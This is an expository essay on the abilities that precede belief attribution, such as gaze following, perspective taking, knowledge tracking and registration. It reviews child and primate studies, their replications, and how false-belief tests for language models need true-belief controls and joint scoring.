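# Stages of social modelling in AI systems before belief attribution

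## What comes before belief attribution in children and animals?

Social modelling is the ability to keep track of what other agents attend to, can see, know and believe. Developmental psychologists have studied for decades how it develops in children. AI researchers now give versions of their tests to language models, to vision-language models (which take in images and text and answer in text) and to agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds. Both fields have focused mostly on the understanding that somebody else can be wrong, which children develop fairly late, after several simpler abilities.

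A kitchen scene shows the difference between judging where someone is looking, what he can see, what he knows and what he falsely believes. A man leaves his cup in a drawer and goes out, and his daughter moves it to a shelf. When he comes back for the cup, he stands in the doorway looking at the kettle, and an open cupboard door blocks his view of the shelf. He cannot see the cup, does not know where it is because he missed the move, and wrongly thinks it is in the drawer. An observer can tell where he is looking from the angle of his head and eyes, and whether he can see the cup by also considering what is in the way. To judge whether he knows where it is, the observer has to consider what he witnessed earlier. To say where he thinks it is, the observer has to keep in mind a claim that is untrue and expect him to act on it. Someone could work out that he does not know where the cup is and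 still have no idea which place he will try.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Much of the research on it goes back to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Wellman (2024) recounts in *Theory of Mind* that primatologists answered no and shelved the question for years, while child psychologists took it up. Belief attribution is the part of theory of mind that involves representing an agent as taking something to be true, whether or not it is.

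### The false-belief task and its control

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published what became the standard test of belief attribution. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses some of it and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they followed, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting does not explain much of this, since the four- to six-year-olds had lost track of where the object started in only about a fifth of their errors.

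Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories, with the boy now wanting either to mislead a rival about where the object is or to tell a friend the truth. A boy who is mistaken about the object's location will send the rival to the right place when he lies. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age, so their first answers were not just lucky guesses.

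In a false-belief task, someone moves an object while an agent is away, and the subject says where the agent will look for it or thinks it is. Younger children do worse than chance because they consistently name the object's real location. Wellman reports that children around the world shift from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically in the preschool years, though earlier in some places than in others.

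Passing a false-belief task is weak evidence of belief attribution without a matched comparison. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) describe the true-belief control, which keeps everything the same except that the agent watches the object being moved, so the right answer is the new location. Three-year-olds typically pass it while failing the false-belief version, which shows that they can follow the story and understand the question. The control also identifies subjects who always name the old location, because they get every true-belief item wrong despite getting every false-belief item right.

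Children may be able to pass both tests without attributing beliefs. Medical Xpress (2021) reports experiments that added a third box, which never held the chocolate. Asked where Maxi would look, young children chose the box where he had left it half the time and the third box the other half. They seem to have reasoned that Maxi did not see the move, so he does not know where the chocolate is and will look in the wrong place. With two boxes, there is only one wrong place to choose, so a child who can tell only that Maxi is ignorant gives the same answer as a child who knows what he believes. Sceptics about four- and five-year-olds also point out that children old enough to pass the false-belief task often begin to fail the control. This is weaker evidence than the three-box result, because Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür found that the errors disappear when the task is changed in ways that leave the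 belief itself the same.

### The order in children

By about their first birthday, infants can follow gaze, meaning they can work out which place or object another agent is looking at. In Phillips (2002), an actor looked with evident pleasure at one of two objects before reaching. Twelve-month-olds expected her to grasp that object, but eight-month-olds did not. Because her gaze and expression both favoured the same object, the experiment doesn't show what infants would infer from gaze alone. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that infants also look at the thing someone points to, rather than at the finger, around their first birthday, and that they use gaze to infer desires and intentions by 14 to 18 months.

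In joint attention, two agents attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does, which requires more than following a gaze. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) summarises the theory of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who places the start of joint attention at about nine months, when infants begin to treat themselves and a partner as a "we" with a common goal. Mao and colleagues place it at twelve months. The ages probably differ because the two accounts define joint attention by different behaviour.

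Perspective taking has two levels. Level 1 is judging whether another agent can see something, and Level 2 is judging how it looks from that agent's position. Children usually manage Level 1 by the age of two or three and Level 2 at four or five. Toddlers who watch an actor reach for pictures expect his choice to depend on what he can see, but not on whether a drawing looks like a duck or a rabbit from his side. At about two, children also show some sensitivity to who knows something and who doesn't. According to Mao and colleagues, children begin to understand false belief at three to four, and this understanding is not fully stable until five or six.

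Ages gathered from separate studies make a rough sort of sequence, because each study has its own children and its own pass mark. For the later part of the road Henry Wellman and David Liu did better in 2004, by giving one battery of tasks to the same preschoolers. Five of the tasks, from easiest to hardest for children in North America and Europe, cover these ideas:

1. Two people can want different things (diverse desires).
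2. Two people can hold different beliefs about one situation, where the child does not know who is right (diverse beliefs).
3. Someone can be ignorant of a fact that the child knows (knowledge access).
4. Someone can believe something that the child knows to be untrue (false belief).
5. Someone can feel one thing and show another (hidden emotion).

These tasks form a strict scale, called a Guttman scale, only if every child who passes a task also passes every easier one. Five pass-or-fail tasks allow 32 patterns of results, but a perfect Guttman scale permits only six, from no passes to five. A Rasch scale instead gives each child an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and sets the chance of a pass at 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), so a child will sometimes fail an easy task and pass a harder one.

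The order has largely held up in new samples. In *The validity and scalability of the Theory of Mind Scale*, the responses of 68 children aged two to five fitted a Rasch scale but not the stricter Guttman scale when all five tasks were included. The German study *Skalierung von "Theory of Mind"-Aufgaben* replicated the scale with 107 children aged three to five. The children did better, and their responses fitted the scale better, when the tasks were given in order of increasing difficulty, so the testing procedure can make a sequence look more orderly.

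Children in China, Japan and Singapore reverse two of the steps, grasping that someone can be ignorant before they grasp that two people can hold different beliefs. Wellman connects this with what parents talk about, since Chinese parents focus on knowing while American parents focus on thinking. Deaf children of hearing parents follow the usual order but often reach its milestones only in adolescence, which Wellman attributes to missing years of conversation about what people think and want.

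Here, a stage is an ability that a system can have without the later ones. Calling two abilities stages may mean only that they are separable, or that they appear in a regular order, or that the later one cannot be acquired without the earlier. A scale is evidence about separability and order, but it cannot establish dependence. Children learn to walk before they learn to read, for example, yet reading does not depend on walking. A scale can sometimes rule dependence out, and the East Asian result comes close to doing so for diverse beliefs and knowledge access, because if each can come first, neither can be a precondition of the other. False belief comes after both of them, whichever comes first, which is consistent with dependence but does not prove it.

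### Do infants and apes pass without words?

This developmental sequence would need revising if infants already attributed false beliefs. The classic false-belief task also places heavy demands on other abilities. As Bloom and German (2000) point out, a child has to follow two characters through a narrative, work out that one of them could not have seen the object being moved, remember both locations, and understand that the question is about where that character will look, not where she should look. Children may therefore attribute beliefs well before they can answer questions about them.

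In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported support for that idea from 15-month-olds, who looked longer, as if surprised, when an actor reached somewhere that did not match her belief. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, then used an eye-tracker to see where 25-month-olds looked before an actor moved. In their film, a puppet hides a ball in one of two boxes while a woman watches from behind a panel with a window above each box. Two practice clips teach the child that after a light and a chime she reaches through the window above the ball. In the test clip she turns away and the puppet takes the ball away, so the child cannot succeed by looking at where the ball is. In one version, she sees the ball go into the left box and then the right before she turns away. In the other, she sees it go into the left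 box only, and the puppet moves it to the right box behind her back before taking it away. A child who looks to where the ball last lay will look at the correct window in the first version and the wrong one in the second. Most of the 20 children in the analysis looked at the correct window.

The result has not replicated well. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce it twice, with 48 and then 78 children. Two of the original researchers joined Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) for *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, which showed the original film to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. After the planned exclusions, 49 children remained, and 22 of them looked to the correct side first, which is no better than chance. Only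 49 of the 90 attentive children had anticipated the reach in the practice clips, which involved no false belief. Kampis and colleagues conclude that if the film does not get toddlers to predict anything, their failure on the test clip is not evidence either way about whether they attribute beliefs.

Kaltefleiter (2022) ran a large replication and found children above chance in one false-belief condition and below chance in the other. Children who looked to where the object last was would produce this kind of split. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four different non-verbal measures. Two did not replicate, and the other two gave limited support. Scores on the tasks did not correlate, although they would be expected to if all four drew on a single understanding of belief.

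Tests of whether young children track knowledge and ignorance have replicated somewhat better than tests of false belief. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) replicated two-year-olds' sensitivity to whether someone is ignorant, but not the looking-time evidence for false belief at 18 months. They also note that a child who tracks only knowledge and ignorance could pass some of the supposed belief tests. The largest study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), was a collaboration of many laboratories whose members included Baillargeon. It found that the anticipatory looks of 703 adults differed depending on whether an agent was knowledgeable or ignorant. The looks of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions. Either toddlers are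 worse at distinguishing knowledge from ignorance than other methods suggest, or where they look is a poor measure of what they understand.

Some recent studies still report positive results. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo (2022) showed toddlers agents who opened a box for a protagonist who wanted a toy. When the agents had not seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the agent who tried to help but opened the box that no longer held the toy. The study did not use eye-tracking to measure anticipation, so the failed replications do not directly undermine its finding. The finding leaves open what the toddlers represent. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) lists explanations that researchers have proposed for infant successes in general: a full grasp of belief, some accidental feature of the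 set-up, a rule that people go to where they last saw an object, or "registration", a stored link between an agent, an object and a place that serves some of the functions of a belief and would be detectable through characteristic errors.

The evidence from animals is similar. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues adapted the eye-tracking method for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Their films showed a person in an ape suit hiding from an actor, then leaving without the actor seeing. When the actor returned to search, the apes tended to look first towards the place where he had last seen the person in the suit. Kampis and colleagues count this among the later successes of the paradigm, along with a version for monkeys. Wellman, relying on a 2021 review of primate studies, accepts that apes and monkeys understand what others want and what they do or don't know, but calls false-belief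 understanding in apes doubtful. A rule that people search where they last saw something would explain the apes' looks as well as it explains the infants'. The apes' stronger results on knowledge than on belief fit the view of some philosophers and psychologists that knowledge is the more basic notion.

Based on this evidence, the sequence is fairly well established for tasks that require a deliberate answer. It is still unclear whether infants and apes have an earlier, nonverbal way of tracking beliefs, and the evidence for it is weaker than it seemed in 2007.

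### Why a trained system might not follow the same order

A language model starts as a network of numerical weights with random values. Pretraining automatically adjusts those weights, over an enormous body of text, so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Vision-language models also train on images paired with text. Post-training then includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, such as good answers to questions, and often reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. Some agents learn by reinforcement alone, through trial and error in a simulated world. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. A researcher can later test these in order, much as a psychologist tests a child at successive ages, except that a checkpoint retains nothing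 from the previous test.

Infants also learn from far less data than ToMnet, a network that learns to predict the moves of agents on a grid. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning that way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

An infant can learn from people's gaze long before it understands sentences about what they think. A model trained on text encounters gaze only where a writer mentions it, but it reads many descriptions in novels, news and gossip of people suspecting, assuming or not knowing things. Training on text should also help most with the difficulties that Bloom and German list, which are following a narrative and parsing the question. If talk about minds determines how quickly deaf children progress and changes the order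 of the scale's steps in China, a model that learns only from language might well begin near the top of the scale.

Some evidence suggests that language models can depart from the order seen in children. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, from families such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on 192 variants of the Maxi story, half with a false belief and half with a true one. Larger models did better on the false-belief items and worse on the true-belief ones. Young children find the true-belief version easier. Adults find it slightly harder, but by a much smaller margin than the models.

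If one ability depends on another, any learner might still have to acquire them in that order. For example, a system might need to work out what Maxi saw before it can work out what he believes. But a text often provides that information directly, by saying that Maxi was out of the room. A model could then answer the question about the chocolate correctly, yet be unable to tell from a photograph of the kitchen which cupboard he is looking at.

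## How can the intermediate abilities be defined?

A language model might correctly predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate but be unable to tell from a photograph which cupboard he is facing. This would count against some claims about stages but be irrelevant to others, because claims that abilities are separable, that they appear in a certain order, and that one depends on another each need a different kind of evidence.

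### Separability, order and dependence

The weakest claim is that two abilities are separable. One system that passes a test of one ability and fails a test of the other is enough to prove this, provided it fails because it lacks the ability and not because the story was long or the photograph blurred. A model that follows gaze but fails false-belief tasks shows that gaze following can exist without belief attribution, but it doesn't show the reverse. That requires a model with the opposite results, like the one that is right about Maxi and wrong about the photograph.

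To establish the order in which abilities develop, researchers have to give learners comparable tests at several points in their development. Suppose a researcher counts an ability as acquired once a system gets 75% of the items right, and that each item has two possible answers on the gaze test and four on the belief test. A system that can work out a share k of the items and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/2 on the gaze test and k + (1 − k)/4 on the belief test. It reaches 75% on gaze when k is one half, but on belief only when k is two thirds. Gaze following would therefore seem to develop first even if k were always the same for both abilities.

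The claim that a later ability depends on an earlier one is the strongest and the hardest to establish. The most direct evidence comes from disabling the earlier ability to see whether the later one fails, or from teaching the earlier one to see whether the later one arrives sooner than it does after the same amount of unrelated training. Dependence is easier to refute, since one system that has the later ability without the earlier one is enough. But the model that is right about Maxi would refute only the claim that attributing beliefs requires reading gaze from pictures. Attributing beliefs could still require some way of finding out what he witnessed.

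### Tracking beliefs without representing them

Everyday words like "sees", "knows" and "believes" are a poor basis for defining the abilities, because philosophers disagree about what each involves. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, avoid the problem by asking what someone could represent that would let her track other people's perceptions and beliefs, within limits, without representing them as such. In their analogy, a person with no idea of toxins can still avoid a lot of toxic food by refusing anything that smells foul. She tracks toxicity by representing odour, which works until she meets a poison that doesn't smell.

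Part of the motivation for defining intermediate abilities comes from experiments with adults. In experiments by Dana Samson and colleagues, adults were slower and less accurate at judging how many objects they could see when the scene also contained an irrelevant figure with a different view. This suggests that they worked out the figure's view automatically. In other experiments, adults took longer to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than a matched question about the facts, which suggests that they don't always work out beliefs automatically. Representing beliefs in full ought to be slow and demanding, because beliefs can have almost any content and interact in many ways. If some tracking of other minds is quick and automatic, it may rely on something simpler than full representations of belief.

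Butterfill and Apperly define abilities simpler than belief attribution by imagining a creature called Lucky, who at first can represent only bodily movements, and giving her one principle at a time. The principles are not strictly true of people, but they only have to give the right predictions in a useful range of cases.

The first principle is that movements form units directed at goals. A goal here is an outcome, such as having the cup in one's hand. Movements are directed at an outcome if movements of the same type have produced it in the past and the present ones happen partly for that reason. Lucky can therefore group a step, a reach and a grasp as fetching the cup without any notion of intention.

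The second principle is that an agent cannot direct an action at a particular object unless she has encountered it. An agent encounters an object when it is in her "field", the set of objects that are close enough, well enough lit and not blocked by opaque barriers, given her posture and, in some species, the direction of her eyes. This could explain why scrub-jays prefer to hide food in places that are distant, dark or out of view when a competitor is present, without assuming that the birds understand seeing. Encountering covers roughly the same cases as seeing, but it doesn't involve how things look, whether they might be illusions, or what they give the agent reason to think.

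The third principle introduces registration. An agent registers an object at a place if and only if that is where she most recently encountered it. This relation, written R(agent, object, place), is correct when the object is at that place. The principle is that an agent can act successfully on a particular object only if she registers it correctly. Butterfill and Apperly apply it to an experiment that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2001, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. In one condition, the dominant chimpanzee saw the food being hidden, but a barrier then blocked its view while the food was moved. The subordinate went for the food more often than when the dominant had watched the move. The second principle cannot explain this difference, because the dominant had encountered the food, but the third can, because the dominant's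 registration was out of date.

So far Lucky can predict that a misinformed agent will fail, but not what the agent will do. The fourth principle treats registration as a cause of action, so Lucky can predict that an agent will act as if the object were where the agent registers it. This lets her pass the standard false-belief task and its true-belief control without representing anything that the agent takes to be true. In the false-belief task, Maxi last encountered the chocolate in the blue cupboard, so Lucky stores R(Maxi, chocolate, blue). His mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard while he is outside. Because he does not encounter it there, the stored relation stays the same, and Lucky predicts that he will go to the blue cupboard. In the control, he watches the move, so the relation becomes R(Maxi, chocolate, green) and Lucky predicts that he will go to the green cupboard.

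The construction shows that a creature could coherently have only the first two principles, for example, which supports the claim that the principles are separable. Butterfill and Apperly explicitly deny that the sequence represents a developmental or evolutionary order. They also do not assume that a minimal theory of mind turns into a full one. It may remain separate throughout life, as the quick way of tracking minds that adults use alongside the slow one.

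### Mistakes about identity

If an observer can pass the false-belief task by tracking registrations, we need another test to distinguish this ability from belief attribution. Butterfill and Apperly look for a signature limit, a pattern of errors that the simpler way of tracking minds predicts and full belief attribution does not. They find one in mistakes about identity. Suppose Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore, and Charly is Samantha. Mitch may not know that they are the same person, so he may not believe that Samantha is in Baltimore. But if R(Mitch, Charly, Baltimore) holds, then R(Mitch, Samantha, Baltimore) must hold too, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. An observer who relied on registrations could not understand why Mitch, knowing where Charly is, keeps searching for Samantha. Registration should also fail for beliefs about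 no particular object, such as the belief that there is some chocolate left somewhere in the house.

Children who can answer questions handle false beliefs about an object's identity roughly as well as those about its location. Rakoczy and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a toy carrot that becomes a bunny when turned inside out. The protagonist sees the carrot go into one box. While she is away, the experimenter turns it into a bunny and puts it back. She returns and sees the bunny being moved to a second box. When asked where she would look for the carrot, four-year-olds correctly chose the first box, and their scores correlated strongly with those on standard false-belief tasks. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy (2018), in *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind tasks*, likewise found that 84 children aged three to six did equally well on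 matched spoken tasks with and without the identity component.

In *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, Low and Watts (2013) recorded where three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults looked in anticipation of an actor's move. At every age, their looks took account of a false belief about where an object was but not of a false belief about which object it was. The adults' spoken answers were right in both cases, so Low and Watts conclude that the looks come from a second, more limited system. One-system theorists reply that the identity task was harder in other ways, for instance because viewers had to picture an object from the other side. The study also depends on anticipatory looking, a method that has since performed poorly in replications with toddlers.

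In *Are There Signature Limits in Early Theory of Mind?*, Fizke, Butterfill and colleagues (2017) measured how toddlers helped instead of where they looked. In their first experiment, a puppet struggled to open a box. In the location version, the puppet's toy had moved to a different box, with or without the puppet seeing. Children who understood that the puppet was mistaken had a reason to open the other box. In the identity version, the experimenter had turned the toy inside out, with or without the puppet watching, and then placed it in plain view in its new form. Children who understood the mistake had a reason to hand over the toy, even though the puppet was still trying to open the box.

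In both of Fizke and colleagues' experiments, toddlers helped differently depending on whether the protagonist had a true or a false belief about location (p = .037 and p = .018), but not reliably so when the belief was about identity (p = .166 and p = .207). The registration account predicts this pattern, but the support is weak, because one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish that the two differ. In a direct comparison, the difference between the two false-belief conditions was significant in the first experiment (p = .037) but not in the second (p = .379). Fizke and colleagues describe the findings as not particularly strong. They also point out that ideal help in the identity version would include showing the protagonist that the bunny is the carrot, which might be too much for a two-year-old.

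Other researchers claim that infants do understand mistakes about identity. In an experiment by Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon, 18-month-olds saw two toy penguins, one solid and one that came apart and could hold a key. When assembled, the second looked just like the first. An actor saw the assembled penguin while the solid one was under a cover, and the infants seemed to expect her to look under the cover for the one that came apart. Butterfill and Apperly answer that infants could expect this without understanding mistakes about identity. They need only expect her to reason about kinds of penguin: the uncovered one looks like the solid kind, and there is always one of each, so the other kind must be under the cover.

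Butterfill and Apperly also proposed a test using a puppet that looks like different characters from different angles. Grazzani, Conte and Datteri (2026), in *False belief attribution in toddlers*, appear to have been the first to run it, with a puppet that was a wolf on one side and a granny on the other. An actress sees the wolf at one end of a screen. Later she sees the granny at the other end, watches it disappear, and reaches behind the screen for the wolf. This makes sense if she doesn't know that they are one puppet, but it is odd if she has seen the puppet turn round. Toddlers who understand what she knows should therefore look longer when she has seen it turn. The 50 toddlers, aged 20 to 24 months, showed no significant difference in looking time.

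This is also what the registration account predicts, but a study this small could easily have missed a real effect. Each toddler saw only one version, which left 25 in each group, and Grazzani and colleagues set a strict significance threshold of .01, so a difference of the medium size they had planned for would reach significance only about one time in five. On the measure that came closest to significance, the toddlers looked more often at the actress's hand when she was mistaken, which is the opposite of what belief attribution predicts. The study also had no location task with the same method, so it cannot show that these toddlers would have done better on a belief that registration can handle.

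### Awareness relations

In 2016 the psychologists Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed a more modest account of what other primates represent. Their "awareness relation" links an agent to a piece of true information. While the link holds, the observer can predict that the agent will act on that information. If the agent has missed a change, there is no link to the new state of affairs, and the observer cannot predict what the agent will do. Because an awareness relation cannot be false, the observer cannot use it to predict a search in the wrong place, as they could with a registration, which persists after the object moves.

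Santos's monkey experiments fit this description. Yale Scientific describes one in which an experimenter watched a lemon roll into box A. A screen then covered her face while the lemon rolled across to box B. The monkeys looked equally long whichever box she then searched, as if they had no expectation, whereas an observer using registrations would have expected her to search box A. When she had seen where the lemon ended up, the monkeys did expect her to search there, so a general lack of interest does not explain the result.

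Martin and Santos's account also differs from one on which monkeys represent ignorance. An animal that understands ignorance might try to cause it in a rival, for example by moving food that the rival has already seen. Martin and Santos find no good evidence that primates do this, though one chimpanzee study may be an exception. Primates do avoid drawing a rival's attention to food it has not noticed. The 2001 chimpanzee experiment doesn't help to decide between the accounts, since the subordinate could have gone for the moved food either because the dominant's registration was out of date or because the dominant was no longer linked to the food at all. The 2016 ape study would count against awareness relations if it holds up, because apes that represented only those relations would have had no expectation about a mistaken actor.

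### The case for cue rules

Registration and awareness relations are both meant to fill a gap between simple cue rules and belief attribution. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk accept that chimpanzees form concepts of the regularities in others' behaviour, but argue that also crediting them with concepts of mental states does not help explain the evidence.

It is difficult to show that a chimpanzee attributes mental states rather than following rules about behaviour, because nobody, chimpanzee or human, can observe a mental state. To conclude that a rival has not seen the food, a chimpanzee must first notice something observable, such as a barrier between the rival's face and the food. If it can notice the barrier, it can also learn that rivals behind barriers leave food alone. The thought "he hasn't seen it" would make no difference to its prediction. More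 experiments of the same design don't help, because each must supply an observable cue. The rules need not be crude. In *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind*, Povinelli and Vonk (2004) describe the alternative to attributing mental states as a psychological system that represents behaviour and reasons about it.

Butterfill and Apperly concede that a being with perfect knowledge of past behaviour and its regularities could predict what people will do without any theory of mind, so no correct prediction can completely rule out cue rules. They reply with findings that cue rules have trouble explaining. In a 2001 experiment by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton, scrub-jays that had previously stolen food later moved food they had hidden in front of an observer, but not food they had hidden in private. Jays that had never stolen did little of this. Both groups had the same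 cue, an onlooker, but only one group had stolen food. A defender of cue rules could say that stealing had taught those jays a new rule about onlookers, but would have to explain how, since they had stolen food and not had their own stolen.

A single stored state can also replace many separate behaviour rules. If an agent has five ways to find out where food is and four things she might then do about it, linking each cue to each action takes 20 rules. A single state that all five cues set and all four actions draw on needs only nine links. The psychologist Andrew Whiten uses this kind of intervening variable to define when an animal has begun to read minds, and registration fits his description once the fourth principle is in place. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly’s “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?”*, thinks that the choice between behaviour rules and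 a full theory of mind was a false one from the start. That seems right about what is possible, but whether any particular animal has an intermediate ability still has to be shown case by case.

### The case for one system from the start

The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects the middle ground for the opposite reason. He thinks that a single system for understanding minds exists from infancy and gradually gains richer concepts, and that young children fail spoken false-belief tasks because these overload their memory, attention or command of language. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* (2015) supports this by showing that such demands affect three-year-olds even on a task that does not require them to answer a question.

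The adult results in Low and Watts's experiment also help Carruthers's case. The adults understood mistakes about identity but still looked in the wrong place, so an error on an identity task cannot by itself show that an adult or infant lacks the concept of belief. Fizke and colleagues reply that if identity tasks were simply harder, children should also do worse on them when answering aloud, but they don't. This reply is good but not conclusive, because a small extra difficulty could affect a half-second look more than an answer with no time limit.

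Critics also question how fixed the limit is. Butterfill and Apperly allow that registration could link an agent to an object's properties as well as its location. If "looks like a carrot" can be one of those properties, a system that tracks this extended kind of registration might pass some identity tasks. The account predicts fewer errors as it permits more extensions, so a signature limit is only informative if researchers fix in advance which properties the simpler system can store.

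A similar dispute about older children has produced a direct test. William Fabricius argues that children pass through two simpler ways of reasoning before they understand belief at six or seven. In his account, they first expect people to act according to how things are. From about four they reason from "perceptual access", expecting someone who has seen everything to succeed and anyone else to get it wrong. Children who reason from reality pass the true-belief control and fail the false-belief task. Those who reason from access fail the control and pass the false-belief task whenever the agent leaves the scene at some point, even if she missed nothing.

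In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) think that four-year-olds understand belief but are confused by true-belief questions because the answers are so obvious. One version of the story in their experiment had two agents, only one of them mistaken, so that asking about the true belief made sense. Neither of the simpler ways of reasoning gives correct answers to both questions in that version. Among children who had passed a separate false-belief test, every age group answered at least 75% of the true-belief questions correctly. The analysis was exploratory, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that four- and five-year-olds have no concept of belief. Rakoczy and Schidelko allow for a weaker claim, that children have the concept but sometimes use the shortcut anyway. A regular sequence of errors can therefore arise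 because children change which method they use, even if they have the same methods throughout.

### Five ways to follow one scene

An extended version of the bunny-and-carrot story shows how the accounts differ. Mia puts her toy carrot in a red box and goes out. While she is away, her brother moves the carrot to a blue box and turns the toy inside out, so that it looks like a bunny. Mia has never seen it turned inside out. When she comes back for her carrot, an observer predicts where she will look. Before she looks, her brother takes the bunny out of the blue box in front of her and puts it in a basket with a lid. The observer predicts again where she will look. In a control version, Mia watches her brother move the carrot from the red box to the blue one before she goes out, and nobody turns it inside out.

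| What the observer tracks | What the observer stores | Control: Mia watched the move | Mia missed the move | Mia then sees the "bunny" go into the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cue rule: people return to the box they last used | The box Mia last used | Red | Red | Red |
| Current line of sight | What Mia can see at this moment | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Who knows | Whether Mia saw where the toy ended up | Blue | No particular place, or any wrong one | Basket |
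| Registration | Where Mia last encountered the toy | Blue | Red | Basket |
| Belief | What Mia takes to be true of the carrot | Blue | Red | Red |

Mia would go to the blue box in the control and the red box in the other two cases. Only the observer who tracks belief gets all three right, but no single column shows this. The cue rule gives the correct answer to both harder questions, including the one about identity, and fails only the control. Someone who tested for a signature limit without a control would therefore mistake this simple rule for belief attribution.

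A better cue rule, that people go to where they last saw a thing, is harder to distinguish from registration because it gives the same three answers. Registration differs in how many other uses the stored information has. With a registration, an observer can also predict that Mia will fail, work out from a successful search what she must have encountered, or move the toy to keep it from her. A rule that allowed all of this would be registration, but no particular number of uses marks the boundary between the two.

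Registration also has to belong to a particular agent, and infants may not meet even this requirement. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) reports a standard false-belief experiment in which the actor was replaced with a newcomer. The 16-month-olds also attributed the first person's true or false belief to the newcomer. If this is how infants usually track beliefs, they could pass the original experiment by linking a toy to a place where people in general will look for it.

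Tracking who knows what becomes ambiguous when one object has two identities. Mia saw the bunny go into the basket, so she knows where the toy is, but she would say she does not know where the carrot is. The table assumes an observer who tracks knowledge by object. An observer who tracked it by description would say that Mia is ignorant and make no definite prediction. When an agent has seen everything, knowledge, a correct registration and an awareness relation all lead to the same prediction, so only cases in which the agent has missed something can distinguish them.

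Level 1 perspective taking is close to judging what is in an agent's field, but Level 2 concerns how a thing looks to the agent, which is not part of encountering or registration. A test with a two-sided puppet requires both Level 2 and belief attribution, so a system could fail it because it lacks either one. A test that involves turning a toy inside out avoids this problem, because everyone present sees the same thing.

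Joint attention is harder to define in terms of registration because it requires each partner to be aware of the other's attention. Butterfill and Apperly say that registrations cannot be embedded in one another, so an observer who can track only registrations could represent that two people have encountered the same cup, but not that each is aware that the other has encountered it. A looser definition, requiring only that two people look at the same object and at each other, would avoid much of this difficulty but would include many cases in which they share nothing.

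The last borderline case is a system that passes the hidden-move and control tests but consistently fails the identity test. In one sense it represents something that can be false, because a registration can be incorrect. A one-system theorist would say that it understands belief but has difficulty with identity. Here it counts as tracking beliefs without attributing them, unless further tests show that some other difficulty caused the errors.

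## What test would tell one stage from the next?

In the story about Mia's toy, an observer who assumes people return to the box they last used answers both harder questions correctly and fails only the control. Passing a single task usually leaves several such explanations open. To show that a system has one ability and not just a simpler one, a researcher needs at least two situations in which the two abilities would produce different patterns of answers.

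### What a single score can hide

Suppose a test has equal numbers of false-belief stories and true-belief controls, each with two possible locations. A system that always names the object's original location gets 100% of the false-belief items right, 0% of the controls and 50% overall. One that always names the current location gets the opposite results and the same overall score. A system that guesses also scores 50% on average. If a system gets credit only for answering both versions of a story correctly, the first two score 0% and the guesser scores 25% on average.

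| What the system does | False-belief items | True-belief controls | Average | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the original location | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always names the current location | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Works out 60% of the stories and guesses the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

Many studies publish only the two separate percentages, but these still put limits on the paired score. If a model gets 90% of the false-belief items and 60% of the controls right, its errors affect at most 10% + 40% = 50% of the pairs. It therefore gets at least 50% of the pairs right, and at most 60%, its score on the controls. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, recommend such joint scoring. They also point out that an influential set of stories by the psychologist Michal Kosinski contained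 only false beliefs, so a system that always named the original location would have got full marks.

The right control depends on the ability being tested. To test whether a system can judge what someone sees, a researcher can swap an opaque screen for a glass one while keeping the person and the object in place. Adding a third box to the Maxi false-belief task distinguishes knowing that Maxi is ignorant from knowing what he believes. Using a toy that turns inside out distinguishes tracking what someone has registered from tracking what they believe.

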